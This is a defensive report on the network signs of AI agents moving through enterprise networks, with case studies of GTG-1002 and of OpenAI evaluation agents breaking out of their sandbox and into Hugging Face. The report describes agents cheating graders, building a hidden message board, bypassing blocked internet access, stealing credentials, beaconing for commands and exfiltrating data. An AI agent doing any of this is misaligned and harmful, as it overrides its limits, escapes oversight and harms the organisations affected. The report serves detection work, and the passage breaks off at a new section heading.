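# Network signs that an AI agent is moving through an enterprise network

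## What is agent-driven lateral movement, and what can a network sensor see of it?

Lateral movement is the stage of a computer intrusion in which someone who controls one system inside an organisation uses it to gain access to another. The first machine intruders gain access to seldom holds what they want. It is often an employee's laptop, and they work from there towards more valuable servers, databases and accounts. In agent-driven lateral movement, an AI agent chooses the steps. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as a command shell, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another).

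Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is an early public account of an intrusion run largely by an AI agent. Attackers used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. A year later, several groups were running ready-made agent frameworks in live intrusions, according to Google findings reported in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). These attackers mostly use standard tools, but Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that the campaigns they tracked left distinct operational traces. Defenders have to find such traces among the traffic of sanctioned agents (those an organisation has approved and runs for its own work), which make many of the same connections.

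### A laptop, a file server, a database and a cloud account

Suppose an intruder controls a laptop in an accounts department. They use it to open a shared folder on the file server, where they find a script containing a database password. They use the password to log in to the database from the same laptop, find a key to the company's cloud account in one of the tables, and then use that key.

The first two moves are east-west traffic, meaning traffic between systems inside the organisation. The third is north-south traffic because it crosses the organisation's boundary to reach the cloud provider. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) limits the term lateral movement to hosts on the same local network, which would exclude the cloud step. A wider definition is more useful here because the cloud account is one of the company's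 systems, just as the database is. Under that definition, lateral movement can include a step that never touches the company's network, because an intruder who copies the key can make the third move from anywhere.

The example requires no unusual software. Larroche points out that intruders commonly move with the same protocols that administrators use to manage machines remotely, such as Remote Desktop (RDP) and Secure Shell (SSH), so a rule that flags these protocols also flags administrators' routine work.

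### The agent's loop as a source of traffic

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program on the user's machine sends the model a web request containing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model's server streams back a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the program runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. Fixing a single bug can take dozens of these exchanges (Yu and Nathan, 2026, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*).

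Each model call goes to a model API endpoint, the network address where programs send requests to a language model. If no connection is open, the agent first looks up the endpoint's name and completes an encrypted handshake. The tool call that follows may create no network traffic, for example if it only reads a local file. Otherwise it can create almost any kind, such as a login to the file server, a database query, a web download, or a request to a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol agents use to find and call outside tools and data sources.

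Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, captured the network packets from 3,114 agent runs and matched them to the agents' session logs. Bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each step. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetched a web page, the capture showed name lookups and a download. When it searched the web, the traffic went mostly to the model's servers, because Claude Code hands the search to them, so the organisation's records would show none of the sites searched. The amount of traffic depended heavily on the task. Dividing the paper's totals gives an average of about 40 connections per run for tasks that produced code and similar artefacts, and about 219 for tasks that involved operating web applications. These agents ran benchmark tasks on cloud servers, so the figures are at best a rough guide to an office network.

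The loop Bolin describes also has a characteristic shape. Each request repeats the whole history, so the uploads grow. If the first request holds *p* bytes and every round adds *d*, request number *k* holds *p* + (*k* − 1)*d* bytes, and *n* rounds send *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. Take an invented case with *p* at 40 kilobytes and *d* at 4. Ten rounds send 580 kilobytes and fifty send 6,900, so five times the rounds make about twelve times the traffic. (Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one from time to time, and the climb starts over.)

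Not every agent's uploads grow with each round. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation describes a single lasting connection that can carry several conversations in parallel, with the program sending only what is new in each round. A record that summarises whole connections would show only one long connection to one address.

### Where the model runs

The traffic that reaches the organisation's own network depends on where the model and the tools run, and this differs between three cases.

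In one layout, an outside attacker runs the agent. In the operation that Anthropic described, Claude ran on Anthropic's service, while the attackers' framework executed commands on "dedicated penetration testing systems". From there the agent tried stolen credentials against the victims' internal APIs, databases, container registries and logging systems. The model calls in this layout pass between the attackers and the model's provider, where a victim has no sensor. A victim can record the command-and-control (C2) channel, through which an intruder sends instructions to compromised machines and collects results, and the internal connections that those machines then make.

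The same goes for the attack on a European telecommunications provider described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The operator gave an agent built on a DeepSeek model a range of addresses to attack, marked three internal hosts as off-limits and checked on it occasionally. When security software blocked a tunnelling tool, which carries one connection inside another, the agent wrote a replacement. Malbear Labs, which found the attacker's files, recommended that defenders watch internal traffic for tunnels. It did not suggest looking for calls to DeepSeek, and there may be none to find in an attack of this kind.

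An attacker can, however, install the agent on a compromised machine, so that its model calls leave from inside the network. An attacker can also use somebody else's model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent whose operators route its reasoning through other people's exposed model servers and gateways. The organisation that owns the server would record model traffic, but it may not be the one under attack. Symantec captured the agent's instructions in a decoy system that did not execute the agent's tools, so the finding is good evidence of how the attackers designed the agent but weaker evidence of what it achieved.

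In the second case, an attacker hijacks a sanctioned agent by planting instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The agent's model calls still go to their usual destination, whether that is a vendor, a company gateway or the machine itself, and only the tool traffic changes. For example, a coding assistant that normally contacts the code repository starts to log in to the database. Help Net Security reports a related case in which intruders who were already inside changed Claude Code's settings files so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. An approved program made the unwanted connection in that case too, although the intruders did not have to mislead the model.

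In the third case, the organisation's own agent exceeds its task without any attacker involved, perhaps because it finds a credential that gives it a shorter route to the goal. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026 when they left a test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the event as having no external adversary, although for Hugging Face it was an outside attack. The model traffic is again the ordinary traffic of a permitted agent. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ thinks that an outside attacker's agent and an internal one pushing against its limits might not behave very differently.

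A detector that looks for model calls will therefore find mostly sanctioned agents and agents that employees installed without approval. It will often miss the outside attacker its owners wanted to catch. Internal connections are what all three cases can have in common.

### What each record shows

A flow record gives the addresses, ports, times and byte counts of one connection, but not its content. For the laptop in the example, flow records would show a connection to the file server, then one to the database, and how much data came back. All of this remains visible when the content is encrypted. The usual problem is sensor placement. Many organisations collect flow records at the internet boundary, but two machines on the same office switch can exchange gigabytes without the traffic crossing it. Even research data have this gap. Larroche examines a widely used dataset that DARPA, the US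 defence research agency, released from a simulated network of 1,000 workstations. Its network logs cover only traffic between inside and outside, so they can't be used to study lateral movement, and its host logs cover only 500 of the workstations.

DNS logs record the lookups that turn names into addresses, including which machine looked up which name and when. This makes them a good place to spot a host's first lookup of an outside service. They don't record what happened after the lookup, and they miss connections made directly to a numeric address and lookups that a program sends in encrypted form to an outside resolver. If one internal server forwards every machine's queries, a log collected beyond that server shows it as the source of them all. DNS often still works where other traffic is blocked. SANS Internet Storm Center recounts that the security company Check Point found ChatGPT's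 code-execution environment blocking outbound web requests but allowing DNS queries, which was enough to carry data out. OpenAI fixed the fault in February 2026. An organisation that has cut an agent off from the web should therefore keep monitoring its DNS logs.

When a program opens a connection protected by TLS, the encryption behind secure web traffic, its first message normally gives the server's name in readable form. A sensor can therefore record that the laptop contacted a particular model provider, but not what it sent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists several cases where a sensor can't get the provider's name this way. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. With aggregators and relays, which pass requests on to model providers, the sensor sees the intermediary's name instead. The IP address alone often doesn't identify the provider, because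 many providers use content-delivery networks that serve unrelated sites from the same addresses. Matching the address to a recent DNS lookup helps, but a lookup stored only on the machine lasted just one to five minutes on the paper's Windows test workstation. A central DNS log keeps the match for as long as the organisation keeps the log.

A web proxy relays users' requests to the internet. If it decrypts the traffic, its log can hold the full web address, the user and the size of each request. Otherwise, the log holds little more than the server's name and the byte counts. Products that classify this traffic rely on catalogues of applications. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's product has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications but cannot discover one that isn't listed. Laptops outside the office and programs that ignore the proxy settings may bypass the proxy. Connections between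 internal machines do not normally pass through it, so its log would not show the first two moves in the example.

Authentication logs record who logged in to what, from where, and whether the login succeeded. They bear most directly on lateral movement because gaining access to another system usually means presenting a credential to it, and the login is recorded whether or not the session is encrypted. Coverage tends to be good for centrally managed accounts but poorer for local accounts, database passwords and SSH keys, whose logins may appear only in a file on the machine itself. A login with a stolen password looks like any other successful login. A credential's name can also mislead. Help Net Security reports that in the intrusions with altered Claude Code settings, the attackers created access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot.

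For the cloud account, the provider's audit log is often the only record of an attacker's activity. It lists requests to the provider's control interface, with the identity that made each one, the action and the source address, so it can show the stolen key being used from an attacker's own machine. Providers generally log administrative actions by default, but often log reads of stored data only if the customer turns on that logging. Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, has a similar log of requests to its control interface. Operators have to configure it, and it omits direct traffic between containers, where much of the movement inside a cluster would take place.

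Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the machine itself and records processes, files and connections. Unlike network records, it shows which process made a connection. Canale and Soulis observe that an unapproved script and an approved application look identical to a network sensor when they call the same model provider. Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool for Windows, can record new processes, network connections and DNS queries, along with the process behind each. A defender could use these records to search for a process that looked up a model provider and then started a shell. Sysmon could also detect local models, whose traffic never crosses the network.

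EDR also has gaps, since unmanaged devices do not run it. Canale and Soulis warn that a detector on a Windows host cannot observe agents inside virtual machines, containers or Windows Subsystem for Linux. EDR can also miss attacks that run through approved programs. The security company Elastic found attackers running commands through Claude Code and the ChatGPT desktop application, according to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*. A rule that ignores everything an approved program does would have missed those commands, but flagging every odd action could produce more alerts than analysts can review.

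The table lists the records in which each indicator appears. Fan-out is the number of different hosts that one source contacts within a set period. A first-seen destination is an outside address or domain that a host, or the whole organisation, did not contact during an earlier comparison period. An agent gateway is a service that passes user instructions to an agent or relays the agent's calls to models and tools.

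| Indicator | Records in which it appears | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| High fan-out inside the network | Flow records; authentication logs for attempts that reach a login; EDR | No sensor between internal machines |
| Unusual internal path | Authentication logs; flow records; cloud and Kubernetes audit logs | Local accounts and keys with no central log |
| First-seen outside destination | DNS logs; TLS server name; web-proxy logs; flow records (address only) | Shared addresses; laptops away from the office |
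| Traffic to a messaging platform | DNS logs; TLS server name; web-proxy logs; EDR for the process | Message content and the account in use |
| Calls to a model API endpoint | DNS logs; TLS server name; web-proxy logs; EDR for the process | Relays, local models, and models that an attacker calls from outside |
| Use of an agent gateway | The gateway's own log; flow records; EDR | Gateways that nobody has listed |
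| Rhythm of the agent's loop | Packet captures; detailed flow records; EDR | Many rounds inside one lasting connection |

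## What did agents leave in the network records of real intrusions?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-documented intrusion by AI agents so far, because both sides have published accounts of it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, released a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices and published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

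OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face held material that would help. All times below are in UTC.

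### The package service

One of the few services the agents could reach was an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and relaying software packages. Agents could use it to install packages without contacting public registries themselves, so a connection from a sandbox to Artifactory was ordinary traffic.

On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began writing their own. OpenAI reports that the shared credentials it had given the agents were enough to build a message board without exploiting anything. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, agents started a new board and wrote their messages as directory names. Wijk and colleagues count over 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, which works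 out to more than 500 an hour.

Flow records would have shown very little of this, because the agents exchanged messages without connecting to one another and each sandbox appeared to be communicating with one permitted host. The evidence was in Artifactory's request log, which showed clients creating thousands of directories, whereas a program that installs packages mostly downloads. Until early July, many of the workloads used the same credential, so an investigator could not have used the account name in a log entry to identify which agent had made the request.

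The agents also used Artifactory to reach the internet. It fetches packages from the internet for its clients, and the agents found ways to make it fetch other things. OpenAI dates the first success to May 26. On the same day, other agents used a separate web cache to set up a small proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a Google search through it.

At the organisation's boundary, a flow record of such a request lists Artifactory as the source, not the sandbox. Since Artifactory normally contacts outside servers, only the destination looks odd. The first outside site that agents reached through the rebuilt service was the Chromium browser project's public bug tracker, at 00:06 on July 8. Later they went through an HTTP testing service and a website that takes screenshots of other pages. None of these is a package registry, and a package service needs only a fairly short list of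 registries, so comparing the service's destinations against that list would have revealed them.

An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this early, around May 26, when it saw an agent using the message board and found cases of disallowed internet access. In its report, OpenAI describes no response to that observation but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier reaction.

### The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19

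On June 27 a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside OpenAI's research environment. In a port sweep, a source tries to connect to the same ports on many machines to see which answer, which is the simplest form of high fan-out. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that it was using Artifactory both as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

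OpenAI doesn't give its reasons. One plausible explanation is that the evaluation was a sanctioned test of hacking ability, where some scanning would be expected. On the evening before the alert, agents had already obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. But they didn't run their own code inside the service until June 29, two days after the alert, so stopping the run on June 27 might have prevented that.

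The next alert came after the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI's report is not quite consistent about what happened next. According to the main text, monitoring systems triggered an alert on July 5, but according to the table of events at the end, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service and opened a security incident.

 Either way, people looked closely at the service because it had stopped working.

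They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and added plugins that could run commands. The same day they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy came online early on July 6, without the shared credential and with limits on the kinds of request agents could make, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board at this point, although the June 27 responders had identified it.

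The repair worked for less than two days. At 12:56 on July 6, Artifactory rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and about 35 hours later an attempt succeeded. The rejected requests were a useful warning because they were attempts from inside the network to use a route that OpenAI had just closed. The report mentions no alert for them.

OpenAI's monitoring tool next raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. The whole attack on Hugging Face happened during that time. The tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls associated with Artifactory's roles, which are sets of permissions that a service or user can take on. Such evidence usually comes from an audit log, not a flow record.

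This alert did lead to action, but responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

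Nobody had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted the company on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's responders discovered the link on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

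### Workers that fetched their orders from a public dataset

The agents first took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and attacked Hugging Face from there rather than directly from OpenAI's network. They also collected access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. As a result, Hugging Face's early records would have shown uploads from real user accounts, arriving from a commercial cloud provider. Uploads from real accounts and traffic from cloud providers are not rare on a site where developers share data.

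At 04:38 on July 11, a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes uploaded datasets, opened a malicious dataset and returned some of the worker's configuration. At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

To control the workers, the agents installed a script that fetched a command file from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the output to the same dataset. This is a form of beaconing, in which a compromised machine connects at regular intervals to check for instructions, and five seconds is a short interval. One worker would make 720 requests an hour, and all 41 would have made 29,520 if they had run the script at once.

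This regularity should be easy to find in flow records or web logs if someone looks for it on this route. But the destination was the company's own platform, which dataset workers contact as part of their work, so a search for first-seen destinations would probably have skipped it. The records also contained no connection between the agents and the workers. The workers contacted the dataset, the agents read it from elsewhere, and an investigator had to link the two. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the timeline's summary, which confirms that the agents' outside base had no direct network path to the cluster.

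The agents used a request-capture service as well as the dataset, and sources differ on which was central. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the longer document, describes the primary channel as the request-capture service, a website that records whatever a program sends to a temporary address. The agents used more than a hundred such addresses, each of them once. OpenAI's report describes the dataset as central. Both descriptions can be right, because different agents built different tools. The security company HiddenLayer found four distinct command-and-control implementations in just two of the public repositories the agents had used, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*.

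A block list of single-use addresses is out of date as soon as a defender writes it. The service behind the addresses stays the same, so a defender would have to ask why a dataset worker needs a request-capture site. As noze points out, the domains involved had excellent reputations, so a filter that scores domains by reputation would have let them through.

### From one worker to several clusters

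The agents next sought credentials. Workers requested temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that provides a cloud machine with information about itself and can issue it keys. They also requested new Kubernetes tokens. Shortly before midnight on July 11, an agent used a worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. With that secret, it listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtained administrator-level access to a cluster.

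OpenAI describes the 54 destinations as ones that the tool advertised, so the figure doesn't establish how many hosts the agent contacted. An agent can get such a list with very few requests to one server. A count of contacted hosts might therefore have stayed low while the agent learned the layout of the whole network. The access tool's own log is a better source because it can show that a dataset worker's credential led to a request for every cluster.

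Early on July 12, agents created a pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers) with access to the underlying machine in one connected cluster, then created a pod in a second cluster. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in a single worker pod to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The first stages may have been faster. According to noze, one stolen credential gave administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43 on July 11, about six and a half hours after the first command in OpenAI's chronology.

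These times are uncertain because the two companies reconstructed events separately, and their times don't always agree. According to noze, commands were running with full privileges in the Modal container from 04:01 on July 9, whereas OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full privileges to 11:34. The gap matters little for the overall story, but it would be a serious problem for anyone matching connections in one company's logs with actions in the other's.

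Some of the agents' exploration left fewer traces than usual in DNS logs. On the morning of July 12, they began looking up the names of Hugging Face's production database servers through a relay, using encrypted web requests that the company's DNS logs would normally miss. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a commentary with the same title as the timeline, that at another point the agent had trouble with DNS and made its program use a fixed address. This leaves a connection in the flow records with no DNS lookup before it, which defenders can search for if they keep both flow and DNS records.

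### Outside machines on the inside

A virtual private network (VPN) gives approved devices remote access to an organisation's internal systems. On the evening of July 11, agents found a key for Hugging Face's VPN among the cluster's secrets. noze reports that the agents enrolled a compromised cluster machine in the VPN about an hour later. At 22:59 on July 12, they also enrolled the container at Modal. Less than two hours later, they were downloading source code through the VPN.

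Before enrolment in the VPN, a connection from Modal to a code repository crosses the network boundary, where most sensors sit. After enrolment, the records show the same connection coming from a VPN address, and it looks like traffic from an approved device. According to noze, the agents could reach 181 enrolled devices this way, using a key labelled for automated software builds.

The enrolment itself is therefore the event to detect. The VPN log can show a new device joining late on a Sunday evening from a commercial cloud provider, with a key meant for build machines. Each detail might have an innocent explanation (build machines often run in commercial clouds), but a new device of this kind is rare enough in most organisations for someone to check. The published accounts do not mention an alert for the enrolment.

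The agents also tested a user's stolen token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform on July 11 and an application's stolen token the next day. OpenAI reports that they gained access to the platform but doesn't describe them using it to send commands.

### How results left

Results went out by several routes, and different organisations held the records. The container at Modal forwarded requests through short-lived tunnels. It returned results through paste services, which publish any text a user submits, and through webhooks, web addresses that accept data from other programs. Hugging Face could not have recorded those connections, because they began and ended outside its network. OpenAI's report describes no alert at Modal, and Modal confirmed that the attack had not compromised its platform.

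Other data moved from private to public areas of Hugging Face's platform. One agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset, where anyone could download them. A sensor at the network boundary that watches for large transfers to unfamiliar destinations would have detected little.

A larger, 731-megabyte file travelled to OpenAI's research environment through Artifactory on July 12. Package services routinely move files of that size, but the source was unusual, and a log of full web addresses would have shown a request for someone's private dataset.

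A single route could carry about one object a minute, according to HiddenLayer's analysis. The security company catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories, uploaded over eight hours and 36 minutes from 17:01 on July 11. It retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files. Because the repositories were public, an outside company could collect part of the evidence that the victim needed.

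The agents had read an internal database, and according to noze, Hugging Face later used network flow logs to rule out bulk extraction from it. The logs count the bytes transferred, which limits how much data could have been taken but doesn't show what the data was.

### Scale, and how Hugging Face noticed

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. noze gives daily totals of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. These figures are second-hand, but they add up to 17,613, the number of actions in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the log.

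That total comes from the agents' logs, which Hugging Face recovered from the container at Modal and then matched with its own logs, so it is not the number of suspicious connections the company could have seen. More than a quarter of the actions date from July 9 and 10, before any production worker had returned anything. Even on July 11, the busiest day, the agents averaged little more than five actions a minute. An ordinary network scanner can open that many connections in a fraction of a second, so a threshold on volume alone would not have singled out this attack.

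The stored content was hard to read because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest only after reproducing the encryption key.

Hugging Face says its anomaly-detection system first detected the attack. The system uses a language model to sort security signals, and the connection between several of them, rather than any single one, exposed the compromise. The company has not named these signals. noze's summary of the later timeline sounds less favourable. It reports that several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their severity as they should have or connected them while the attack was running.

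The two versions are consistent if the correlation came late, which the dates make more likely. They conflict if the first means that the system caught the attack early. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the agents had entered on the Saturday before. They remained active for about 46 hours after their first command on a worker, until the security team cut off their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

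### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic reported that the agent peaked at several operations a second while trying stolen credentials on the victims' internal systems, faster than any human operator could sustain by hand.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 through suspicious activity on its own service, then closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. As the model's provider, it had the agent's instructions and tool output, which a victim lacks. Anthropic's account of the campaign is therefore good evidence of what the agent attempted, but it does not show which attempts set off alerts at the targeted organisations.

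### The cases against the indicators

Published cases include only intrusions that somebody noticed, linked to an agent and chose to publish, so quiet or unrecognised ones are missing. The Hugging Face case also left an unusual amount of evidence. Few victims will recover the attacker's logs, and even fewer will have a technical report published by the attacker. The agents may also have been noisier than a criminal or a spy would be. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders of their tasks.

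In the table, "visible" means a suitable sensor or log could have recorded the activity, "alert" means a published account reports one, and "action" means responders took steps to stop the activity.

| Indicator | OpenAI's research network, May to July 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | GTG-1002's victims, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fan-out inside the network | Visible; alert on June 27; no action, as the evaluation continued | Partly visible: about 54 clusters listed, perhaps in few connections | Visible: credentials tried against many systems |
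| Unusual internal path or use of identity | Visible; alert on July 19; action the same day | Visible: worker to cluster secrets, then outside machines on the VPN | Visible: logins with stolen credentials |
| First-seen outside destination | Visible: package service to a bug tracker and a screenshot site; staff saw disallowed access in May | Visible: request-capture addresses | Not reported |
| Regular polling for commands | Not reported | Visible: every five seconds, to the company's own platform | Not reported |
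| Traffic to a messaging platform | Not reported; the agents used the package service instead | Visible in the platform's log: stolen tokens tested | Not reported |
| Calls to model APIs or agent gateways | Ordinary traffic of a sanctioned evaluation | Not visible: the models ran at OpenAI | Not visible: the model ran at Anthropic |
| Failure of an overloaded service | Visible; alert on July 5; action the same day | Not reported | Not reported |
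| Several signals taken together | Not reported | Alert; action by July 13 | Not reported |

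## Does contact with many internal hosts reveal an agent?

Contact with many internal hosts (high fan-out) is evidence that something is exploring the network, but identifying it as an AI agent requires other evidence. An intruder who doesn't know a network has to find out what is on it, often with a port sweep like the one OpenAI's monitoring flagged on June 27. A person with a scanning tool, a worm, or the company's own inventory software can produce the same pattern.

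### What to count

Fan-out is the number of distinct hosts to which one source opens at least one connection on a chosen set of ports, such as those for remote logins, within a set time window, such as an hour. A fan-out figure means little unless the source, ports and window are specified. A stricter version counts only the hosts that the source did not contact during a baseline period, which is an earlier stretch of activity used for comparison.

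Suppose a laptop makes 300 connections to a file server and 20 to a mail server in an hour, plus one Remote Desktop connection to each of 12 colleagues' machines. That is 332 connections and a fan-out of 14 over all ports. If the laptop connected to both servers last week but to none of the colleagues' machines, 12 of the connections are first contacts, all on the Remote Desktop port. An analyst would want to see those 12, which are less than 4% of the connections.

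A host's fan-out has to count only the machines to which it opened connections. A file server with 500 users exchanges data with 500 machines but may open almost no connections itself. If the flow records don't mark which side opened each connection, the server can look like a heavy scanner. Fan-out also doesn't count ports, so a program that tries a thousand ports on one machine has a fan-out of one.

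A defender needs to count the hosts each source contacts over both a short time window and a long one. A source that contacts a new host every ten minutes reaches only 6 in an hour but 144 in a day.

An agent can contact many internal hosts quickly, even though it waits for the model between commands. A single command can start a scanner that tries every address in an office subnet at the scanner's own speed. The resulting burst of connections reflects the tool and its settings much more than the model.

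### Setting a threshold

Early detectors judged every source by the same threshold for the number of hosts contacted. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) gives several examples. Network Security Monitor flagged any source that contacted more than 15 hosts within its time window. Snort's default was 5 hosts in 60 seconds, and the two laboratories in the study had set Bro to 20 hosts. Feng and Sakurai (2025) report in *Network Intrusion Detection* that Snort and Bro, now called Zeek, are still widely used. The thresholds above are from 2004, however, and today's defaults may differ.

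A threshold of 20 is far too high for a laptop that normally contacts four internal machines and far too low for a monitoring server that contacts thousands. A defender could instead base each host's threshold on its own history, by recording its fan-out for every hour of the past four weeks and choosing a level that it exceeded in only 0.1% of those hours.

Four weeks contain only 672 hours, so the 0.1% level is essentially the level of the busiest hour, and one unusual afternoon can determine it. A new laptop has no history, and if an intruder was already active during the four weeks, the baseline includes the intrusion.

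Pooling data from similar hosts gives a more stable estimate of the threshold. Fifty laptops in the same accounts department, for example, supply 33,600 hourly values, and a new laptop can use the group's threshold on its first day. The hosts in a group should do the same job, not just share a subnet, because an administrator's laptop among the accountants' would raise the threshold for everyone. Requiring a host to exceed both its own threshold and the group's removes some false alarms, but it misses a host whose activity has risen only to the level of its busier neighbours.

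Even a strict threshold produces regular false alerts. If 1,000 hosts each exceed their threshold in 0.1% of hours with no intruder present, analysts get an average of one alert an hour, or 24 a day. The alerts also tend to come in clumps. When a company moves a popular service to new servers, hundreds of laptops contact those servers for the first time on the same morning.

### The sequential test for scanning

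In connection records from the two laboratories, Jung and colleagues found that the share of first contacts that failed separated scanners from other sources much more clearly than the number of hosts contacted. Someone with a legitimate reason to connect usually has a correct name or address. A scanner guesses, so many of its attempts go to addresses with no machine or to machines that don't offer the service.

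Their method records whether each source's first contact with each new host succeeds. It assumes that a harmless source succeeds with probability 0.8 and a scanner with probability 0.2. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results so far fit a scanner than a harmless source. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 4, because a scanner fails with probability 0.8 and a harmless source with probability 0.2. Each success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

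The defender chooses how often the test should catch a scanner (β, here 0.99) and how often it may flag a harmless source (α, here 0.01). The test tracks how many times as likely the results are from a scanner as from a harmless source. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches β/α, or 99, a threshold that follows from a result of the statistician Abraham Wald. Because every series of results that ends in an alarm is at least 99 times as likely from a scanner, the chance of a correct alarm is at least 99 times the chance of a false one. The test classes the source as harmless when the ratio falls to (1 − β)/(1 − α), or 1/99.

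Four failures in a row give 4, 16, 64 and 256, so the fourth raises the alarm. A success along the way delays it:

| First contact with | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | Failure | 4 |
| Host 2 | Failure | 16 |
| Host 3 | Success | 4 |
| Host 4 | Failure | 16 |
| Host 5 | Failure | 64 |
| Host 6 | Failure | 256: alarm |

With these numbers, the rule raises an alarm when a source's failed contacts outnumber its successful ones by four, and passes the source as harmless when successes outnumber failures by four. The rule doesn't use the time between contacts, so it needs no separate time window for slow scans.

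Jung and colleagues calculate that a scanner would make an average of 5.4 first contacts before the test reached a decision. Their formula assumes the ratio can stop exactly at 99, but each first contact changes it by a factor of four. With their other assumptions unchanged, the average is about 6.6. These factor-of-four changes also reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.4%, from the 1% the test was designed for.

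On the larger laboratory's records, the test caught all 121 scanners in the comparison that the site's own system had flagged, while Snort caught 63. The test needed an average of 4.0 contacts to detect a scanner, and Bro needed 21.4. The test wrongly flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless sources, nearly all of them web crawlers and proxies.

The paper also reports that the test detected 96% of all scanners at that site and Bro only 15%, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the test's speed on the 121 independently flagged scanners. Most of the scanners in the comparison (692) were sources that the researchers had labelled as suspects because more than 80% of their first contacts failed. The test relies on the same property, and Jung and colleagues call their own argument nearly circular.

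### Moving the test inside the network

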